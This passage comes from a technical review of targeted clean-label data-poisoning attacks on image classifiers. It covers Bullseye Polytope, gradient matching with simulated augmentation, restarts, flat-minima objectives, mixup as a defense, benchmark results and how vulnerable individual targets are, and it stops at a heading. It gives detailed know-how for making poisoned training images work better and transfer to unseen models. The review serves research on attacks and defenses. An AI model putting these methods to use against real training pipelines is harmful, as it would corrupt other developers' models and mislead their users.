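There is little direct evidence that dropout helps. Zhu and colleagues compared results with and without it only in a plot of losses for a single target, and they did not compare success rates. In that plot, dropout greatly reduced Convex Polytope's loss on the victims but only slightly improved the best loss that feature collision reached.

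*Bullseye Polytope* tested a refinement, which averages the poisons' features over several random dropout draws at each step. Let $\bar z_r$ be the center of the poisons in feature space on draw $r$, $\mu$ its mean over all possible draws and $V$ its total variance. If the target's features $z_t$ stay fixed, the expected loss with $R$ independent draws is

$$\mathbb E\Big\|\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar z_r-z_t\Big\|^2=\|\mu-z_t\|^2+\frac{V}{R}.$$

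The first term is the distance the attack is meant to reduce, and the second is noise from dropout. More draws reduce the noise and make the center easier for the optimizer to find.

In end-to-end fine-tuning, using three draws instead of one raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points. The gain was smaller in linear fine-tuning, about 3 points when the surrogates and victims shared half their training images. In the standard linear experiment, three draws nearly doubled the attack's running time and five draws tripled it.

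Extra draws did not help Convex Polytope, possibly because it recalculates each poison's weight at every step and so can compensate for some of the noise.

### Simulated augmentation

Victims commonly flip or shift each training image at random every time they use it. An attacker cannot predict the individual flips and shifts, but can prepare for the usual kinds by minimizing the average loss over them:

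$$\min_{\Delta\in\mathcal C}\ \mathbb E_a\big[\mathcal B\big(A_a(x+\Delta),\theta\big)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal B$ is the gradient-matching loss and $A_a$ is one random transformation. At each step, Geiping and colleagues randomly shift, crop and possibly flip each poison, then resize it to the original resolution.

The attacker changes the original image, but the network receives the transformed one, so the gradient has to pass back through the transformation. This is possible because each pixel in the transformed image is a weighted average of up to four neighboring pixels in the original. Once the random draw has fixed those weights, the transformation is just a matrix multiplication, and the gradient passes back through the transpose of that matrix:

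$$\nabla_\Delta\mathcal B=A_a^{\top}\,\nabla_{x'}\mathcal B,\qquad x'=A_a(x+\Delta).$$

For example, flipping a row of pixels $(a,b,c)$ gives $(c,b,a)$. If brightening the first pixel of the flipped row would lower the loss, the attacker should brighten $c$. After a shift of half a pixel, the first pixel becomes $(a+b)/2$, so its gradient is split equally between $a$ and $b$. Pixels outside the crop receive no gradient at that step. Repeating this with new random crops and flips favors pixel changes that work under many of them.

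The technique requires no extra passes through the network. Geiping and colleagues tested it against an ensemble on ResNet-18, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and pixel changes limited to 16. Each row covers ten targets, with eight newly trained victims per target.

| Surrogates | Attacker simulates augmentation | Victim uses augmentation | Success rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | 100% | 0 |
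| 1 | no | yes | 32.5% | 12 points |
| 8 | no | unclear | 79% | 12 points |
| 1 | yes | yes | 91% | 6 points |

In the first row, the attack succeeded on all 80 victims, although each had its own initialization and batch order, so those differences did not measurably weaken it at this pixel limit. Victims' augmentation cut its success by two-thirds, and simulating the augmentation restored most of it.

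MetaPoison showed nearly the opposite pattern. It needed many surrogate models, but data augmentation during the victim's training weakened its poisons only a little. It also used a different objective and different pixel limits, so the most important source of variation seems to depend on the attack.

The third row is hard to interpret because the table appears to mark the ensemble's victims as trained without augmentation, but the caption describes simulated augmentation as a replacement for the ensemble, which makes sense only if those victims were trained with augmentation. If so, the ensemble also restored much of the lost success. The 12-point gap between the last two rows is smaller than its standard error, so simulated augmentation may be no more effective than eight surrogates, but it requires far less computation.

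### Restarts

The search for good poisons is nonconvex, so the result depends on the random pixel changes it starts from. Geiping and colleagues run the search eight times, which takes eight times as long, and keep the set of poisons with the lowest loss on the surrogate.

Restarts help only if a lower loss on the surrogate predicts greater success on victims. Suppose that across restarts, the victims' success rate has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and a correlation of $r$ with how low the surrogate loss is. If both are roughly normally distributed, keeping the best of $R$ restarts raises the expected success rate by

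$$r\,\sigma\,m_R,$$

where $m_R$ is the expected maximum of $R$ standard normal values, about 1.42 for eight restarts. With $\sigma$ equal to 10 percentage points, a perfect correlation would add 14 points, a correlation of 0.3 would add about 4, and no correlation would add nothing.

MetaPoison gives some reason to doubt that the correlation is high. Its poisons kept improving long after the surrogate loss had leveled off, so from then on the loss would have been almost no help in choosing the best version. Huang and colleagues also computed six sets of poisons for one bird from different random seeds and trained 300 victims on each set. The results were nearly identical, so $\sigma$ was close to zero and choosing among the sets would have helped little.

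The evidence that restarts help is stronger for gradient matching. Geiping and colleagues plotted success against computing time and found that more restarts improved success even with a single surrogate. Stopping each search after 50 steps instead of 250 reduced success from 91% to 40%. Poorly optimized poisons are therefore clearly worse, but this does not show that small differences in loss between finished sets matter. The ablation table above does not test this either, because the attack used eight restarts throughout. Geiping and colleagues did not report how surrogate loss correlated with success on victims across restarts.

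An attacker could avoid relying on the surrogate loss by training new networks on each candidate set and keeping the set that works best. VenoMave, the speech attack, similarly stops as soon as its poisons work on a newly trained network. For gradient matching on CIFAR-10, testing eight candidate sets on one network each would take 320 epochs of training, while the whole search takes the equivalent of about 20. Testing each set on only one network would also give just a rough estimate of how often it succeeds.

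### Flat minima

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, start from the observation that many different weight settings fit the poisoned data well. Ideally, the attacker would choose poisons that work even on the least favorable of these settings. Searching through all of them is impractical, so the researchers consider only small changes $v$ to the weights of one trained surrogate:

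$$\min_{\Delta\in\mathcal C}\ \max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\ \mathcal L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta(\Delta)+v\big).$$

Suppose one set of poisons gives the attacker a loss of 0.1 at the surrogate's weights but 2 a short distance away, while another gives 0.3 and 0.5. The first set is better under the ordinary objective, but the second is better under this one. "Flat" here describes the attacker's loss on the target, whereas in most other work on flat minima it describes the training loss.

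He and colleagues added this idea to gradient matching. Let $\theta^*$ be the surrogate's weights and $g$ the gradient of the attacker's loss there. The most harmful small change is approximately $\hat v=\rho\,g/\|g\|$, a step of length $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The attack measures the target's gradient at $\theta^*+\hat v$ and adjusts the poisons to match that gradient instead of $g$. A first-order approximation shows the effect:

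$$\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*+\hat v)\ \approx\ g+\rho\,\frac{H_{\text{adv}}\,g}{\|g\|}\ =\ \nabla\big(\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}+\rho\,\|\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}\|\big)(\theta^*),$$

where $H_{\text{adv}}$ is the table of second derivatives of the attacker's loss. Training on the poisons should therefore reduce both the attacker's loss and its steepness. The change takes very little extra computation, because the surrogate's weights stay fixed and the attack has to calculate the new target gradient only once.

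He et al. set $\rho$ to 0.05, so their search covers only a tiny region around the model's weights. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and changing each one by 0.000015 would move the model that far. A victim model trained from a different random start will end up much farther away. They also acknowledge that their objective does not explicitly cover changes of architecture.

The attack nevertheless beat ordinary gradient matching in every reported comparison. On newly trained ResNet-18 networks, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the success rate rose from 73% to 80% at a pixel limit of 16 and from 35% to 48% at a limit of 8. On CIFAR-100 with a limit of 8, it rose from 62% to 87%.

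They also tested CIFAR-10 poisons made on ResNet-18 against three other architectures at a limit of 16. One was a pre-trained vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and has a very different structure from a ResNet.

| Victim | Gradient matching | Share of its ResNet-18 rate | With the flatness objective | Share of its ResNet-18 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 73.1% | – | 80.1% | – |
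| MobileNetV2 | 68.5% | 94% | 75.2% | 94% |
| VGG11 | 42.9% | 59% | 47.6% | 59% |
| Vision transformer | 36.2% | 50% | 41.5% | 52% |

The flatness objective raised the attack's success rate on all four architectures, but it didn't make the attack much less dependent on the surrogate's architecture. With or without the objective, the attack lost nearly the same proportion of its success when moved to a new architecture. On VGG11, for example, both versions kept 59% of their ResNet-18 success rate.

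The success rate also depended on the radius $\rho$. It was 76.5% with $\rho=0.01$, peaked at 82% with $\rho=0.1$ and fell to 69% with $\rho=0.5$, which is below the rate for ordinary gradient matching.

He and colleagues then combined the flatness objective with ensembles. With one surrogate, the attack took 157 seconds and succeeded in 80% of trials. With two, success rose to 83.5% and the attack took about twice as long. With four, success rose to 86.3% and the attack took nearly five times as long as with one. Going from four to eight doubled the time but added less than one percentage point. Using eight initializations with one surrogate gave a similar result, 86.2% in 1,380 seconds. It isn't clear whether the initializations were restarts of the poisons or new starting weights for the surrogate, since the paper discusses both.

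### Strong augmentation as a defense

Some victims use much stronger augmentation than crops and flips. Mixup blends two training images and their labels:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j,$$

with a new random $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for each blend. Cutout blanks out a random square of an image. CutMix fills the square with part of another image and mixes the labels in proportion to area. Victims usually adopt these methods to improve accuracy, but they also change what the network learns from a poison. If mixup blends a poison equally with a clean image, for example, a pixel change of 16 shrinks to 8 and the poison's label counts for only half.

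He and colleagues trained ResNet-18 victims on the same kinds of poisons in five ways. These included ordinary training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), training with the Adam optimizer instead, and sharpness-aware minimization, which seeks flat minima of the training loss.

| Victim's training | Gradient matching | With the flatness objective |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| Adam | 80.2% | 85.4% |
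| Sharpness-aware minimization | 74.3% | 80.7% |
| Cutout | 82.4% | 90.3% |
| Mixup | 58.4% | 65.5% |

Only mixup reduced the attacks' success rates, by about 15 percentage points for both. Cutout raised them by 9 to 10 points, so stronger augmentation does not always protect the victim. He et al. suggest that mixup weakens poisons because it changes the training data drastically, but they do not explain the Cutout result. Even with mixup, both attacks succeeded in more than half the trials.

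Mixup also partly weakened other kinds of poisoning. It reduced the success rate of Sleeper Agent, a triggered backdoor attack based on gradient matching, from 92% to 70%. He et al. also tested an availability attack that adds "error-minimizing" noise to every training image so that networks learn the noise instead of the objects. Networks trained normally on these images reached 21% accuracy on clean test images. Mixup raised this to 41%, compared with 95% for networks trained on clean data.

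*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026), a survey of availability attacks, also finds mixed evidence. It cites one study in which mixup and CutMix weakened backdoors, and a claim from another that error-minimizing noise could withstand mixup, CutMix and Cutout. The survey calls the effect of augmentation on poisoning attacks "unpredictable" and recommends more research.

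Part of the uncertainty comes from testing attackers who did not expect the defense. Preparing for it can make an attack much more effective, as simulating crops and flips did for gradient matching. The survey also describes availability attacks that researchers adapted to counter grayscale conversion, another augmentation.

Geiping and colleagues found that attackers also benefited from preparing for a defense that limits the size of each training gradient and adds random noise to it. If the attacker hadn't prepared, the defense could reduce the attack's success rate below 15% only by lowering the victim model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. An attacker who knew the noise level could apply the same limit and similar noise while computing the poisons, and Geiping and colleagues found this to be a good basic counterattack.

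He and colleagues did not test poisons designed with mixup in mind, so their figures may overstate how well it protects a victim. Simulating mixup should be technically easy, because blending is linear in the pixels and gradients can pass through it as they do through a crop. But the attacker would have to find poisons that work across many partner images and blending weights, and the pixel limit may be too tight to allow that.

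## How far do reported success rates fall under realistic training?

Each team that proposed an attack chose its own networks, pixel limits and training settings, so published success rates are hard to compare. Schwarzschild and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with two sets of experiments. In the first, they recreated the original tests of four attacks and then changed one condition at a time. In the second, they ran six attacks under the same rules.

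Two of the four rebuilt attacks are feature collision and Convex Polytope. The other two are triggered backdoors, which need a small patch on the test image. The clean-label backdoor attack distorts the base images to make them harder to recognize, then adds the patch. The hidden-trigger backdoor attack makes poisons whose features match those of a patched image, so the poisons don't show the patch.

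### Changing one condition at a time

The original feature collision experiments had 30 trials each and the Convex Polytope experiments had 50, and each method used the same trained networks in every trial. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials per test, randomly choosing one of ten trained networks, a target, a class and a set of base images for each trial.

In their version of the feature-collision test, the attacker makes 50 poisons with the target overlay and no strict pixel limit. The victim is a variant of AlexNet, an older and simpler image network, and it retrains all its layers on the same CIFAR-10 images used for its original training. The Convex Polytope test keeps the original linear fine-tuning setup, using a ResNet-18, five poisons, 500 images and a pixel limit of 25.5. In both tests, the attacker knows the victim's pre-trained weights.

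| Change to the original setting | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% | 86% | 59% |
| Normalization and augmentation, Adam optimizer | 42% | 37% | – | – |
| Normalization and augmentation, SGD optimizer | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 victim | 4% | 88% (no change) | 80% | 18% |
| Pixel limit of 8 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 56% |
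| ResNet-18 pre-trained on CIFAR-100 | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Architecture unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | 86% (no change) | 2% |

Feature collision was the most fragile attack. Either a strict pixel limit or a ResNet-18 victim alone made it fail almost every time. Convex Polytope's success rate fell by only 8 percentage points under the strict limit, which could be chance.

For these two attacks, only the last row measures poison transfer. In the other rows the attacker apparently still has the victim's own pre-trained network, so a lower rate means that the attack itself got weaker. Feature collision succeeded 4% of the time on a ResNet-18 whether or not the attacker knew that network. The drop from 92% to 4% in the last row therefore says little about transfer, because the attack fails on a ResNet-18 anyway. (The study doesn't state which surrogate it used for the ResNet-18 row.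 But the hidden-trigger attack scored 18% there and 2% in the last row, so the two tests must have differed.)

Schwarzschild and colleagues added normalization, which puts pixel values on a standard scale, and augmentation to the victim's pre-training. The lower success in the augmentation rows may therefore come from the better network that this pre-training produces, rather than from random crops and flips disturbing the poisons' pixels. Augmentation raised ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images from 87% to 95%. For AlexNet, the combined changes raised accuracy from 74% to 82% with Adam and 86% with SGD. A more accurate network probably separates the classes more widely in feature space, so a poison has to move farther to reach the target.

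According to the study, models trained with SGD are much harder to poison. Convex Polytope's results fit this claim, since its success rate fell from 37% to 12% when SGD replaced Adam. Feature collision's rate rose from 42% to 51%, although the standard error of that difference is about 7 points. The clean-label backdoor's drop to 1% is even harder to attribute to SGD or augmentation, because its original paper had already used both.

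### Why separate pre-training data helped the attacker

Convex Polytope's success rate rose from 88% to 100% when the victim's network was pre-trained on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has different classes from CIFAR-10, so this setting is closer to how developers use pre-trained networks. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that every attack except the clean-label backdoor did better in it. All the CIFAR-100 networks were ResNet-18s, so the proper comparison is with the ResNet-18 row. Against that row, feature collision rose from 4% to 16% and the hidden-trigger attack from 18% to 25%.

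The study doesn't explain the improvement, but one plausible reason is that the CIFAR-100 networks were never trained to distinguish CIFAR-10's classes. A linear classifier on top of one such ResNet-18 reached only 80% accuracy with 2,500 training images, so the classes probably overlap in the network's feature space and a poison has less distance to cover. The CIFAR-100 networks were trained with SGD and augmentation, the same combination that cut Convex Polytope's success to 12% on networks trained on CIFAR-10. So the choice of pre-training data can affect poisoning success more than the training recipe does, and realistic conditions don't always make poisoning harder.

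### Dataset size

Papers usually state the poison budget as a percentage of the training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether this makes results comparable by enlarging the training set while keeping the poisoned share at 1%.

| Attack | 5 poisons in 500 images | 50 in 5,000 | 500 in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 46% | 63% | 78% |
| Convex Polytope | 100% | 88% | 26% |
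| Clean-label backdoor | 6% | 10% | 92% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26% | 50% | 53% |

Convex Polytope looks twice as strong as feature collision when the training set has 500 images, but only a third as strong when it has 50,000. Success rates therefore show which of two attacks is better only if both used training sets of similar size.

Judging by their printed errors, most of these figures come from about 50 trials. Convex Polytope's 100% success rate also conflicts with its 88% in the baseline test, which used the same five poisons and 500 images. The gap is unlikely to have arisen by chance, and the study doesn't explain it.

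### The common benchmark

The benchmark limits pixel changes to 8 and uses the same randomly chosen targets and base images for every attack. It has one part for linear fine-tuning and another for training from scratch, each on two datasets.

For linear fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the victims start from networks pre-trained on CIFAR-100 and train a new classifier on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 250 per class. The attacker may alter 25 of these images and knows the weights of one ResNet-18. Schwarzschild and colleagues test the poisons on this ResNet-18, then on a VGG11 and a MobileNetV2 that the attacker has not seen. For training from scratch, the attacker alters 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and one new network of each architecture trains on the altered dataset for 200 epochs with SGD, crops and flips.

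The other dataset, Tiny ImageNet, has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. For fine-tuning, the networks are pretrained on the first 100 classes, and the attacker poisons 250 images from the remaining classes. The attacker has access to a VGG16 but not to the other two networks tested, a ResNet-34 and a MobileNetV2. The from-scratch test trains a VGG16 on all 200 classes, again with 250 poisons.

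The table gives the scores from the study's main text. Where the appendix gives a different score for the same test, the appendix score follows in parentheses.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, known network | CIFAR-10, unseen networks | CIFAR-10, from scratch | Tiny ImageNet, known network | Tiny ImageNet, unseen networks | Tiny ImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% (16%) | 7% (3.5%) | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
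| Convex Polytope | 33% (24%) | 7% (4.5%) | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | – | – | 26% | – | – | 32% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% (3%) | 6.5% (3.5%) | 1% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% (2%) | 9.5% (4%) | 2.7% | 3% | 0.5% | 0% |

On both datasets, Bullseye Polytope's success rate on unseen networks was only a tenth of its rate on the known network. On CIFAR-10, it beat Convex Polytope by at least 52 percentage points on the known network, but by at most 4 on the unseen ones. Centering the target made the attack much stronger on the known network but did little to help it transfer to unseen ones.

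The from-scratch column for CIFAR-10 is an average over three architectures. Gradient-matching poisons made on a ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time on new ResNet-18 networks, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. No other attack succeeded more than 4% of the time on any of the three.

The effects of separate changes on Convex Polytope's success rate also don't simply add up. In the one-change tests, the attack succeeded 80% of the time with a pixel limit of 8 and 100% with separate pre-training data. The benchmark combines these two conditions and keeps the poisoned share of the class at 10%, yet the attack succeeded at most 33% of the time on the known network. The benchmark's fine-tuning set was five times larger, which may be part of the reason.

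### New weights or a new architecture?

One version of the study tests linear fine-tuning in a grey-box setting, where the victim has the same architecture as the surrogate but different weights. The researchers trained the ResNet-18 networks identically from different random starts, so this test separates the effect of new weights from that of a new architecture.

| Attack | Poisons | Known weights | Same architecture, new weights | Other architectures |
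|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 25 | 16% | 7% | 3.5% |
| Feature collision | 250 | 93% | 27% | 17% |
| Convex Polytope | 25 | 24% | 7% | 4.5% |
| Convex Polytope | 250 | 49% | 9% | 5% |

With 250 feature-collision poisons, the success rate fell by 66 percentage points when the victim's weights came from a different random start, and by another 10 when its architecture also differed. When the attacker relies on one surrogate and a frozen feature space, knowing the victim's architecture helps little without knowing its weights. But for gradient matching, the architecture matters more than the random start.

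The same version reports results for end-to-end fine-tuning, where 25 feature-collision poisons succeeded 4% of the time even on the known network. Convex Polytope succeeded 17% of the time on that network and 4.5% of the time on other architectures.

### How precise the scores are

Schwarzschild and colleagues print a margin of one standard error beside each rate,

$$\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)/N},$$

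where $\hat p$ is the observed success rate and $N$ the number of trials. For 45 successes in 100 trials this is 5 points. One standard error either way covers the true rate only about two-thirds of the time, so a reader who wants 95% confidence should double it.

The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%, where it gives an error close to zero. If an attack had fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures, the researchers set $\hat p$ to ½, which gives the largest error the formula allows. An entry such as "1% ± 5" therefore overstates the uncertainty. If an attack's true success rate were 6%, the chance of seeing at most one success in 100 trials would be less than 2%.

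The standard errors for unseen networks may be too small. Bullseye Polytope's 8.5% success rate has a standard error of 2 points, which is what 200 independent trials would give. But there were only 100 sets of poisons, each tested on two networks. If the same targets tend to be easy to attack on both networks, the true standard error could be nearly 3 points.

Low attack success rates also include ordinary classification mistakes. On the benchmark's fine-tuning images, classifiers built on the unseen VGG11 and MobileNetV2 networks mislabel 25% and 20% of clean test images. If the attacker's label is a random one of the nine wrong classes, an unpoisoned network would give the target that label about 2.5% of the time. Feature collision's 3.5% in the appendix is then barely distinguishable from no attack, while Bullseye Polytope's 8.5% still shows a small effect.

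On Tiny ImageNet, Schwarzschild and colleagues ran only 25 from-scratch trials of each attack. *Bullseye Polytope* highlights its attack's 44% success rate in those trials, which was the highest of any attack and 12 points above gradient matching. That lead amounts to three targets and has a standard error of about 14 points.

### Inconsistent figures

With augmentation and SGD, Convex Polytope's success rate falls steeply from 88%, to 19.09% according to the study's text or 12% according to its appendix. The 12% is more credible, because 100 trials can produce only whole percentages. This is one of several inconsistencies in the study.

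The fine-tuning scores are harder to reconcile. The main text gives higher rates than the appendix for every attack except Bullseye Polytope, whose scores are identical in both. The gaps for feature collision and Convex Polytope on the known network could be due to chance if the two sets of scores come from separate runs, but the study doesn't specify whether they do. These two attacks and Bullseye Polytope rank in the same order in both sets.

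The study also contains smaller errors. It reports the hidden-trigger attack's from-scratch average as 2.67%, but the three results, 0%, 4% and 1%, average 1.67%. It also states that this attack's baseline already had a pixel limit of 8, but elsewhere gives the limit as 16.

The public leaderboard that Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues maintain lists a 32% success rate for feature collision on unseen Tiny ImageNet networks, while the paper reports 2%. The paper's figure is probably right, because it comes with the 5-point error used only for very low or very high counts.

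Two papers report different success rates for gradient matching on MobileNetV2 in the same benchmark. Geiping and colleagues report 36% and the other paper reports 25%, although their ResNet-18 and VGG11 rates are identical. Each paper's average agrees with its own MobileNetV2 figure, so the difference isn't a misprint in a single cell. On MobileNetV2, the attack keeps 80% of its ResNet-18 success rate according to the first figure and 56% according to the second.

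### Objections to the benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues included few victim networks in the benchmark so that researchers with modest resources could take part. Training from scratch took 455 hours on one type of graphics card, compared with under five hours for linear fine-tuning. But gradient matching succeeded 25% of the time on one unseen network and 8% on another, so the average depends heavily on which architectures are included. Replacing VGG11 with two relatives of ResNet would have made the same poisons look much more transferable.

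The images are also small, and it isn't obvious whether this favors the attacker or the defender. Geiping and colleagues' attack did better on ImageNet photographs than on CIFAR-10 at the same limit on pixel changes, but it poisoned a much larger share of the attacked class.

The benchmark tested several attacks outside the conditions they were designed for. *Bullseye Polytope* points out that training from scratch is a much harder setting for attacks meant for fine-tuning, so its 2.3% success rate on CIFAR-10 is unsurprising. The 44% on Tiny ImageNet is more surprising, though it may have helped that the poisons covered half a class and the attacker knew the victim's architecture. Convex Polytope was also at a disadvantage because it was designed for many surrogates and three times the pixel limit. The benchmark does not include MetaPoison.

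These points make the benchmark less reliable as a ranking of attacks. They cast less doubt on the low scores on unseen networks, because real attackers can't choose how the victim trains either. The benchmark also makes attacks easier in one way, since the surrogate and all the victims' networks learned from the same CIFAR-100 images. The earlier tests without shared data suggest that a real attacker would do worse.

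A larger poison budget would help the attacker. Increasing the number of poisons from 50 to 250 raised feature collision's success rate on the known network by 70 percentage points, although Schwarzschild and colleagues call the gains from more poisons "almost always small". Their ensemble tests suggest that using several surrogates may also help.

The benchmark paper defends its limit of 25 poisons as already large. To estimate how many images one source might control, it counts the sources of the first 100 Google Images results for each CIFAR-10 class. The most common source supplied from 5 images for "frog" to 14 for "dog". An attacker who controlled such a source could poison roughly 5–14% of a class, and the benchmark allows 10%. In a dataset with 1,000 classes, 10% of one class is only 0.01% of all the images. An attacker who posts pictures on many sites could exceed this, but 250 poisons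 out of 250 images would require control of every source.

### Later results on the benchmark

The leaderboard still lists only the six original attacks. Teams that submit new entries must publish their poisoned datasets so that others can check the scores, which may have discouraged some teams from submitting. Results on the benchmark have appeared elsewhere.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, a paper revised in July 2025, modified gradient matching to take account of the gradients' lengths. Clean-label poisons start out correctly classified, so their gradients are small. Even if they point in the right direction, they may be too weak to outweigh the clean images. The new objective multiplies the squared distance between the gradients by the original measure of their angle:

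$$\|g_p-g_t\|^2\left(1-\frac{\langle g_p,g_t\rangle}{\|g_p\|\,\|g_t\|}\right),$$

where $g_p$ is the average gradient of the poisons and $g_t$ that of the mislabeled target. The product is zero whenever the directions match, whatever the lengths, so a perfect solution of the original problem also solves this one. The difference lies in how the search proceeds. Within a tight pixel limit it never gets to zero, and the extra factor rewards poisons that close the remaining distance.

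All the poisons in the table come from ResNet-18 surrogates, and the gradient-matching rows use Geiping and colleagues' figures.

| Objective | Surrogates | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction only (gradient matching) | 1 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Direction only (gradient matching) | 4 | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Distance only | 1 | 19% | 7% | 30% |
| Product | 1 | 52% | 42% | 20% |
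| Product, with surrogate retraining | 1 | 38% | 27% | 6% |
| Product | 4 | 61% | 57% | 19% |

With one surrogate, the gains on ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 are no larger than their standard errors. The gain on VGG11 with one surrogate and the 20-point gain on MobileNetV2 with four are more convincing. The product also made the attack less dependent on architecture. With one surrogate, its success rate on VGG11 is 38% of its rate on ResNet-18, compared with 18% for ordinary gradient matching. The flatness objective, by contrast, raised success everywhere by about the same proportion.

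Two rows are puzzling. Matching distance alone did badly on ResNet-18, as Geiping and colleagues had also found, but gave the best result on VGG11. Retraining the surrogate on the poisoned data during the attack lowered success here, although it helped in the paper's other experiments. Chen and colleagues do not explain this.

### Other recent comparisons

Those other experiments used a pixel limit of 16 and targeted cars. The attacker had ten photographs of a car, and the researchers tested the victims on different photographs of it. Poisons made on VGG11 with the product objective succeeded in 84% of tests on new VGG11 networks, compared with 75% for ordinary gradient matching. The rates were 80% and 61% on ResNet-18, 74% and 41% on MobileNetV2, and 61% and 51% on LeViT-384, which includes attention layers. On Swin V2, a vision transformer, poisons made with the product objective succeeded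 in 41% of tests.

These losses are much smaller than those the benchmark shows for poisons going from ResNet-18 to VGG11. Chen and colleagues picked VGG11 as the surrogate because its poisons transferred best, so the figures reflect a favorable choice of surrogate. MetaPoison's earlier tests had the opposite result, with a VGG network as the poor surrogate and a ResNet as the good one. Attackers don't yet have a reliable general rule for choosing the surrogate's architecture.

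The same paper tested an attacker who prepares for augmentation (crops and flips) that the victim never uses. The table shows success rates on ResNet-18.

| Attacker simulates augmentation | Victim uses augmentation | Gradient matching | Product objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 82% | 90% |
| yes | no | 12% | 34% |
| no | yes | 39% | 63% |
| no | no | 39% | 79% |

In this experiment, poisons did worst when the attacker simulated augmentation that the victim didn't use. An attacker who doesn't know whether the victim augments its images is therefore safer leaving augmentation out, since the worst-case success rate is then 39% or 63% instead of 12% or 34%. In practice most developers do augment, which favors an attacker who simulates it.

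*Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) also reports success rates against undefended victims. Targeted poisons succeeded 3–10% of the time in black-box fine-tuning, close to the benchmark's scores, and gradient matching succeeded 34–71% of the time against networks trained from scratch.

In 2026, Han and colleagues tested their defense using the benchmark's attack settings. Without the defense, gradient matching succeeded in 75% of 20 trials with a pixel limit of 8, compared with 45% of 100 trials in the benchmark. Han and colleagues don't discuss this gap, which is nearly three standard errors and so unlikely to be due to chance. In their tests, the attack succeeded in 95% of trials at a limit of 16 and 100% at a limit of 22. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 30% of trials on a VGG16 trained from scratch on Tiny ImageNet, which is compatible with the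 benchmark's 44% given so few trials.

Han and colleagues' feature-collision result is much lower than the benchmark's budget tests would suggest. On a known, frozen ResNet-18, 500 poisons, or 1% of the training images, succeeded in only 15% of trials. Schwarzschild and colleagues reached 93% with 250 poisons, which made up 10% of their training images. Han and colleagues' undefended classifiers were also 95% accurate, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and far above the 80% of the benchmark's CIFAR-100 networks. If their network had already learned the classes under attack, its lower vulnerability agrees with the one-change tests, where separate pre-training data made poisoning easier.

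Han and colleagues didn't test any architecture the attacker hadn't seen. The 2026 survey *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* notes that researchers still rarely evaluate poisoning attacks under realistic conditions.

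## How much does success depend on the target, the photo and the random seed?

A success rate of 50% can mean that an attack always works on half the targets, or that it works half the time on every target. Most papers report only the average, which hides the difference.

In a study first posted in 2025, Xu and colleagues measured how much success varied between attacks. They used gradient matching to try to make models mistake each of the first 100 airplanes in the CIFAR-10 test set for each of the nine other classes, which made 900 attacks. Each attack altered 1% of the training images, and they trained eight ResNet-18 victims from different random starts on each set of poisons. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks worked on all eight victims, while 17.44% worked on fewer than 40% of them.

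Huang and colleagues had noticed the same thing with MetaPoison in 2020. When they used poisoned frogs to attack 20 airplane images, success varied widely between images. They concluded that the image matters more than the pair of classes. Averages over class pairs seem to vary less. In *Bullseye Polytope*, the attack succeeded in 41% of trials across all 90 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, compared with 47% for the frog-to-ship pair used in its main tests.

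### Predicting which targets are easy

Xu and colleagues expected images that clean networks classify easily to be hard to poison. To measure this, they trained $M$ clean networks from different random starts for $N$ epochs each, and counted how often the networks gave the target its correct label:

$$\text{EPA}=\frac{\text{number of correct predictions}}{M\times N}.$$

Each network labels the target once after every epoch, which gives $M\times N$ predictions. On CIFAR-10, with 100 networks and 40 epochs, each image's ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) summarizes 4,000 predictions.

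They then attacked the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each class. Among airplanes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the high-EPA images and 93.83% of the time on the low-EPA ones.

This history can reveal differences in vulnerability that don't show up in a finished network's confidence. In one test, the attacker tried to make networks classify two groups of airplane images as birds. Clean networks ended training with an average confidence above 99.8% in the correct label for both groups. But the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the group with an average EPA of 0.996 and 91% of the time on the group with an average EPA of 0.925.

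Adding more poisons helped little against resistant targets. For ten high-EPA targets, poisoning 5% of the training set instead of 1% raised the success rate only from 64% to 73%. For ten low-EPA targets, the attack still succeeded 70% of the time with only 0.1% of the training set poisoned.

### How reliable is the measure?

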